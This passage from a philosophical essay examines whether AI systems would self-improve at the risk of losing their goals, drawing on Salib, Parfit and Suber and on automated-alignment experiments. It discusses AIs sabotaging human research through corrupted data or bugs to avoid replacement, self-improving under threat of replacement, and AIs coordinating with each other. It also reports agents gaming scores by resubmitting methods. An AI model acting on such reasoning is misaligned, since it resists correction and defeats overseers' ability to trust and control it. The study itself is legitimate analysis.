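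He therefore predicts that when AI systems reach roughly human ability, progress will level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". People and AI systems would then be working on the same unsolved problem with similar abilities, and people might solve it first.

The orders that begin with alignment worry Salib less than the table suggests, because they are likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so in that case they would probably solve alignment soon as well. One reader replied that an AI that can pass its goals to a successor may still have goals that are terrible for people. Salib's reasoning is reassuring only if people find the solution and use it in time.

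In the first two orders, an AI improves itself before it recognizes any risk, so its original goals may already be gone when it first tries to preserve its goals. From then on, it would protect whatever goals it had at that point.

The claim that understanding comes first is convincing for an AI that improves itself on purpose, but trial and error can improve a system that understands nothing about its goals. The agents Shao and colleagues studied kept changes that scored well and became less safe without weighing the risk. Salib doesn't count narrow, unaware systems as self-improving, though he considers them a serious danger.

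Salib notes that GPT-4 could explain why one AI might fear another, but a model can explain a risk without applying the argument to its own decisions. The model mentioned earlier that reasoned about what retraining would do to its values is better evidence that the concern can affect behaviour.

### Worse odds under pressure

The 40% threshold applies if AI1 can stay unchanged indefinitely. Suppose instead that someone will replace AI1, with probability r, by a system that has other goals, an outcome AI1 considers as bad as a failed AI2. Staying is then worth 100(1 − r) − 500r, and the threshold falls to 40% × (1 − r). If AI1 has an even chance of being replaced, it should improve itself when its goal has more than a 20% chance of surviving. If replacement is 90% likely, that chance only has to be more than 4%.

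Salib recognises that competition could push AI systems into improving themselves even when they would all prefer to stop. He thinks they may cooperate better than people do. Two systems could show each other their code to prove what they intend, and exact copies could predict each other's plans to some degree. Very few systems might be able to improve themselves at first, which would also make an agreement easier.

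But a system can prove its intentions this way only if the other system can understand its code, and he concedes in a footnote that understanding the code may be hard. AI1 can't find its own goals among billions of parameters, so a rival probably couldn't find them either.

He also suggests that AI systems might delay human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. They would have their own motive to do so, because people are likely to stop running old models when they have better ones. But the risk of being replaced could just as easily persuade AI1 to improve itself first.

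Even if most AI systems declined to improve themselves, the exceptions could matter more. A system has no reason to wait if it doesn't care whether its values survive, or if it has a simple written goal that it can copy into a successor and check. Systems with complicated learned values, including any that had learned to care about people, would hold back longest.

### AI systems that already train other AI systems

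By 2026, AI systems were doing some of the research that improves other AI systems. This doesn't test Salib's prediction, because people decide what the research is for, and a model that helps train its successor when told to hasn't decided that a successor is a good idea. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes an early stage of automation in which AI agents carry out fairly open-ended tasks while people set the targets and main directions.

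Recent experiments are more relevant to his claim that alignment comes last. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each, they had five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on a small model. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their results.

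A method's score depended on how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed on three to five benchmarks. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also reduced the bad behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

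The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers had submitted ideas for. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

Another experiment comes closer to AI1 and AI2. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on an automated test of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

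So a weaker AI can improve a stronger one's behaviour without being able to read goals from its parameters, which Salib thought AI1 would have to do. For measurable behaviour, alignment may not come last. But people chose the ten behaviours, and the researchers didn't measure whether Opus came to share Sonnet's goals. They also don't know whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

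AI1 could copy the method. It could offer AI2 metal, a bending machine and a mould, see which it chose, and retrain it until it chose to bend. This would preserve the preference for bending, as long as AI1 knows that it loves bending. The tests would miss any value that AI1 doesn't know it has.

AI1 would also have to interpret its test results honestly. The researchers caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. An AI strongly motivated to upgrade itself could likewise repeat its own tests until one happened to favor the upgrade.

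Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone, partly because separate pieces of evidence may share the same mistakes. Suppose AI1 designs five tests, each of which would miss a lost goal one time in five. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it only once in 3,125 cases. If there is also a 10% chance that all five share a blind spot, they will all miss it about one time in ten. If AI1 was certain beforehand that the upgrade would damage its goal, a pass on all five tests shouldn't reassure it. If it thought damage and survival equally likely, and a successor that kept the goal would always pass, a clean result raises the chance of survival to about 91%, which meets a threshold of 40% but not one of 99%.

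## Whether the changed agent is still the same agent

An agent could correctly predict its future values and still doubt whether the agent holding them will be itself. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will automatically give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise never to agree, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his "corrupted later self".

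In middle age the Russian does ask, as he foresaw. People agree on what he now wants but disagree about whether he can release his wife from her promise. Most people think that whoever receives a promise can waive it, as long as he is in his right mind. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend can ignore his later pleas, because addiction clouds his judgement. But the Russian's judgement is clear. Parfit argues that his wife can consider herself still bound only if the man asking is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

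A hospital could be in her position. Suppose that before the scheduler retrains itself, it sends the hospital a request never to let it take away free days, regardless of any later request. After retraining, it sends an explanation of why the rule is a mistake and a request to drop it.

### Hardware, psychology and chains

On the physical criterion of identity, a person continues to exist if enough of his brain survives as the brain of a living person, and nobody else has enough of it. The young socialist and the middle-aged landowner are then the same man. The nearest equivalent for a machine is its hardware, which gives odd results. If the hospital copies the scheduler to a new server and wipes the old one, the old scheduler has ceased to exist, although nobody on the wards could tell. Parfit imagines a similar case for people, in which one machine scans and destroys a traveller's body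 on Earth and another builds an exact replica on Mars. Anyone who accepts the physical criterion would conclude that the traveller dies.

The psychological criterion depends instead on connections between earlier and later states of mind. There is a connection when someone remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or still has an earlier belief, desire or trait. Parfit defines two relations:

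- Psychological connectedness is the holding of particular direct connections. It comes in degrees, and it is strong if there are at least half as many connections over any day as in the lives of nearly all actual people.
- Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A must be the same person as C. Strong connectedness doesn't carry over in this way, so identity can't consist in it. Parfit was strongly connected to himself the day before, as he was on that day to himself a day earlier, and so on, but he wasn't strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier. The criterion uses continuity instead, because continuity does carry over.

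Suppose each modification replaces a random 5% of an agent's current values, and two versions are strongly connected if they share at least half their values. Neighbouring versions share 95%. After n modifications, the expected share of the original values is 0.95ⁿ, which is 51.3% after 13 and 48.8% after 14. The fourteenth successor is therefore no longer strongly connected to the original, but it is still continuous with it, because each version is strongly connected to the next. After 100 modifications, an agent that began with 200 values would have about one of them left, yet it would still be the same agent by the psychological criterion.

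These figures assume that every value is equally likely to change. If each modification removed only original values, none would be left after 20 modifications. If 60% of the values were protected, the overlap would never fall below 60%.

The connections must also have the right kind of cause. The narrowest version of the criterion requires the normal cause, so someone whose character changes radically because of direct tampering with his brain lacks continuity of character. Parfit himself would accept any cause. On the narrowest version, it is hard to say what the normal cause is for a neural network. Training gave the scheduler its values, so further training looks normal, while editing its parameters by hand looks more like tampering.

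By both criteria, the landowner is the same man who asked for the promise. He has the same brain, and each day of his life is connected to the next, from his youth onward. If identity is what matters, his wife has no reason to think of her young husband as gone.

### Why identity might not be what matters

Parfit uses the case of a man who divides to argue that identity is not what matters in survival. Surgeons transplant half of the man's brain into the body of each of his two identical triplet brothers, and two people wake up with his memories and character. If only one transplant had succeeded, he would have survived as that person. He can't be both, because they are two different people, and nothing could make him one rather than the other. Parfit concludes that he is neither, but that dividing is about as good as ordinary survival, because his relation to each of them contains everything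 that ordinary survival does.

Parfit writes this as PI = R + U, where PI is personal identity, R is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, and U is uniqueness, meaning that R holds with only one future person. The second successful transplant removes U but doesn't change the man's relation to the first survivor, so most of what matters must be in R.

Someone who believes in souls can resist this argument, since the man's soul might have gone to one survivor and not the other. Parfit accepts that identity could matter if people were separate entities such as souls, but he thinks the evidence is against this view. Without such an entity, it may be pointless to ask which of two copied schedulers is the original. Parfit compares this kind of question to asking which party was the French Socialist Party after it split in 1881, which one may be unable to answer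 even knowing everything that happened.

R includes connectedness as well as continuity, and Parfit thinks both matter. A man could stop loving everyone he loves and lose all his present aims without any break in continuity, but he would have good reason to regret it. Parfit suggests speaking of "successive selves" to describe such losses, much as historians divide England's past into medieval and Tudor periods. The Russian's plea makes sense in these terms, because his wife can be loyal to the self she married and believe this self no longer exists, while knowing she has had only one husband.

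Parfit admits that this way of speaking suits only cases with a sharp break. The Russian's ideals may fade slowly, and the agent that modifies itself 14 times has no sharp break either. In such cases, Parfit recommends talking directly about how much connectedness remains. The retrained scheduler's authority to withdraw its old request would then shrink gradually rather than disappear at a particular upgrade.

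It also matters which traits change, not just how much changes. Parfit imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction, along with all memories of a wretched life. He would be glad of this even though he would lose much connectedness. By the same reasoning, an agent that expects to lose 5% of its values should ask which 5%. The scheduler might welcome losing its taste for neat-looking rosters, but not its regard for free days.

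### Whether the young man can bind the old one

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the Russian's arrangement undermines itself. Parfit finds it plausible that nobody can bind another self by a promise. But if the landowner is a different self, the young man is giving away somebody else's land. If the two are close enough for the young man to give the land away, the landowner also seems close enough to take back the young man's request.

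Beck adds that the wife will have changed too. After twenty years, she may also be a new self, bound by neither the promise nor her marriage vow. She would then no longer be the wife whose consent the document requires. Even if she is still the same self, her vow bound her only until her husband's death, and his loss of his ideals may have counted as his death and left her a widow.

A defender of Parfit could reply that the law gives the land to a person, not a self, so the document is valid whatever happens to the young man's ideals. The promise could then be a matter of degree, with the wife still partly bound and her husband still partly able to release her. Beck considers this possibility too and says no one knows whether his partial power to release her would cancel her partial obligation. The hospital would face the same difficulty, because it could measure how many values the scheduler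 has kept and still not know how much weight to give the old request.

Responsibility raises a similar problem. Parfit (1973) argued that weak connections can reduce what people deserve for past crimes and how far past commitments bind them. In the later book, he considers someone who robs a bank in the morning and blames a past self in the afternoon. Others can reasonably reply that it was him, because almost nothing about him has changed. The excuse would be less absurd from an AI that had retrained itself between morning and afternoon, so one would have to blame the AI for breaking the connection on purpose.

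### How people judge a changed person

In *The Essential Moral Self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) report five experiments on which changes people think would turn someone into a different person. One question was about a man called Jim who can't remember anything from before an accident but otherwise thinks and acts as he always did. Participants judged that people changed most when they lost or gained moral traits such as honesty or empathy. Memory mattered too, especially memory of one's own life. Basic abilities such as perception mattered about as little as physical traits.

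Later studies found the same pattern in children aged 8 to 10, and in adults whether they were thinking of themselves, a friend or a stranger. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the original study, a successful 2025 replication by Feldman and Wong.

The direction of the change also affects people's judgements. In a 2015 experiment, the philosopher Kevin Tobia described a man whose character changed after an accident. In one version he went from kind to cruel, and in the other from cruel to kind. Participants were more inclined to call him a different person if he had become cruel. This may be because adults tend to think another person's "true self" is morally good (Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young, 2015). They would then see the man as losing his true self when he becomes cruel and finding it when he becomes kind.

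This makes the judgement depend on the values of the person making it. Suppose the Russian's wife is a socialist and his father thinks that estates should stay in the family. She would think that a good man is gone, while his father would think that the same man now has better values. If there is a fact about whether he survived the change, it can't depend on who is judging.

The participants also may not have been judging identity at all. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* reports Starmans and Bloom's objection that this research confuses identity with similarity. People who say that a friend is "a different person" since her divorce usually mean that she has changed a lot, and they still expect her to repay what she borrowed. To answer the objection, the paper looks at what people owe one another after such losses. But duties may not give a clear answer either, because when researchers asked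 who would inherit a person's obligations after a brain transplant, participants disagreed.

In other experiments, judgments of identity depended mainly on memory. *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I* describes one that used a hypothetical case in which surgeons transplant Jim's brain into another body. Participants judged the recipient to be "still Jim" only if Jim's memories survived the operation. A second team replicated the result, though the chapter raises doubts about the method.

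Such judgements are better evidence of how people would treat a changed AI than of whether it is the same AI. For example, nurses might see a scheduler that lost its records as the same system with a bad memory, but see one that no longer gave weight to their days off as a new system.

### Whether to trust oneself with the power to change

Unlike the Russian, who can only wait for his ideals to fade, the machine that the philosopher Suber imagines in *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002) can read and rewrite its own code. Suber assumes that the machine is a moral person with desires of its own, and asks whether anyone should trust themselves with so much power over their own mind.

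Suber is concerned with deep changes, which might let a machine believe whatever it wishes or count a couple of hundred objects at a glance, rather than shallow ones like drinking coffee to stay alert. He expects machines to have precise tools for deep changes long before they know how to use them. A machine might soon work out how to enlarge its memory, but making its jokes funnier would probably take a great deal of trial and error, which is about as dangerous on one's own mind as it is in brain surgery. One misplaced parenthesis could leave the machine unable to understand or repair the damage. Language models' poor forecasts of how fine-tuning would change them support Suber's expectation that the tools will come before the knowledge.

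Suber also describes "desire surfing". A machine rewrites itself to get A, and as a side effect comes to want B. It rewrites itself again to get B, and comes to want C. Like Gandhi with his series of pills, it may become something it would once have found abhorrent. Suber nevertheless thinks outsiders have no right to stop it if it consents to every step and harms nobody else. Many adults are happy to be people their younger selves would have strongly disapproved of. He counts only consent the machine gives before a change, because anyone can be altered to approve of the change afterwards.

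In a note, he allows an exception for a machine that wants B only because it operated on itself clumsily, since one might regard its later consent as the result of a mistake. But in desire surfing, every desire after the first is a side effect of this kind, so the exception could cover nearly the whole series.

Suber argues that whether the machine should trust itself depends on which of its desires is stronger, because the power to modify itself helps the stronger desire. He gives the example of an alcoholic who wants to drink and also wants to stop wanting to. People in this position often know what they should do but lack the will to do it. A machine would find it hard to discover the right change to its code, but could then make the change without any struggle. However, if its desire to drink were stronger, it would have no reason to make the change, and it might even delete its wish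 to stop.

Suber thinks keeping a back-up only shifts the problem to deciding when to restore it. If the machine agreed beforehand that others should restore it after a botched change, doing so is a kindness. But if the new version is competent and likes what it has become, restoring the old version against the new one's will is like "deprogramming" a Methodist who has converted to Islam. Suber imagines an original, Hal 1.0, and a modified copy, Hal 1.1, each wanting to erase the other.

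Suber concludes that competent machines would deserve the same respect for their risky choices as competent people. This depends on treating a bad modification as harm the machine does to itself. If Hal 1.1 is someone else, then Hal 1.0 has harmed another being without its consent, and Suber allows outsiders to prevent harm to others. The prior agreement to use a back-up has the same weakness as the Russian's document, because in both cases an earlier self overrules a later one.

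### Weights, characters and conversations

For a language model, the agent could be the weights or the model family, as in Hao and Ho's list, but it could also be the character the model presents or a single conversation.

| What happens | If the agent is the weights | If the agent is the character | If the agent is one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning leaves the character as it was | Strictly, a new agent | The same agent | Later conversations are new agents anyway |
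| Fine-tuning changes the model's values | Strictly, a new agent | A new agent if the change is large enough | Later conversations are new agents anyway |
| A prompt gives the model a different personality | The same agent | A new agent | The same agent if the conversation continues |
| A conversation ends | The agent survives | The agent survives | The agent ends |

Some of Parfit's imaginary beings resemble these candidates. He discusses Thomas Nagel's idea of a "day-person", who exists only as long as one uninterrupted stream of consciousness and so dies when it falls asleep. A conversation with a language model has a similar beginning and end, whether or not any consciousness is involved. Parfit thinks the break between one day-person and the next is unimportant, because people wake up with yesterday's memories and plans. A language model that keeps no records begins each conversation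 without them, so the break matters more in its case. If the model saves notes and reads them the next time, the break matters less.

Simultaneous conversations with one model are closer to a case that Parfit takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A machine makes many replicas of a woman called Mary Smith, and the replicas then lead separate lives. Williams calls them tokens, or instances, of one person-type. The conversations share a character in much the same way, although no memory of one carries over to the others.

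Parfit doubts that anyone could think of herself as the type, because a type in the strict sense is abstract, like a number, and would survive the destruction of the universe. An AI that identified with its character in this sense would have no reason to fear deletion unless it cared whether instances of the character went on existing.

If R is what matters, we don't have to choose a single candidate. One conversation may be strongly connected to another through beliefs and traits, but not at all through memories or intentions. After fine-tuning, many of those beliefs may remain while some values are gone. Someone who knew all this could still ask whether it was the same agent, but the answer might only be a choice about how to use that phrase.

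### Goals that refer to the agent

Salib is right to set identity aside for goals about the world. If the scheduler's goal is for nurses to get their free days, it can compare a future in which it keeps its present form with one in which a successor does the scheduling, because a free day counts the same whoever grants it.

Suppose AI1's goal is to maximise the metal that AI1 bends. It can bend 100 tonnes as it is, or retrain itself into a system that will bend 1,000 tonnes and value bending metal just as much. Retraining is worth 1,000 tonnes if the retrained system counts as AI1, but nothing if "AI1" means the present weights, in which case AI1 should refuse. The forecast is the same either way, so the decision depends on which system counts as AI1.

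The result changes again if connectedness comes in degrees. Suppose AI1 counts a successor's metal in proportion to the values that the two share. It should then accept an upgrade that keeps 95% of its values only if the upgrade raises output by more than about 5.3%, since 1 / 0.95 is about 1.053. If AI1 instead counts all the metal from any version that shares at least half of its original values, and none from other versions, the first 13 such upgrades may be worth having. The fourteenth would leave less than half of the original values, so AI1 would count none of the metal made after it.

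Parfit would say that AI1 is worrying about a label. He considers a man who wants to be a successful novelist and is about to divide into two people. If one of them writes the novels, Parfit thinks it makes no rational difference whether we call that person the original man. A human might accept this and stop caring about the label. This is harder for AI1 because the label determines what counts as success, so AI1 would have to change its goal to stop caring about it.

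Salib's argument against copying also depends on identity, because an exact copy competes with AI1 for metal only if it is a different agent. If AI1 is the character that both share, metal the copy acquires also counts toward AI1's goal, and the two have no reason to fight. Salib says that training rewards a system for what it does itself, but developers often run many copies at once during training and use all their results to adjust one set of parameters, so "itself" could mean one copy or all of them. If training never rewarded one copy at the expense of another, AI1's goal may not distinguish between the two meanings, and AI1 would have to choose one before deciding whether to make a copy.
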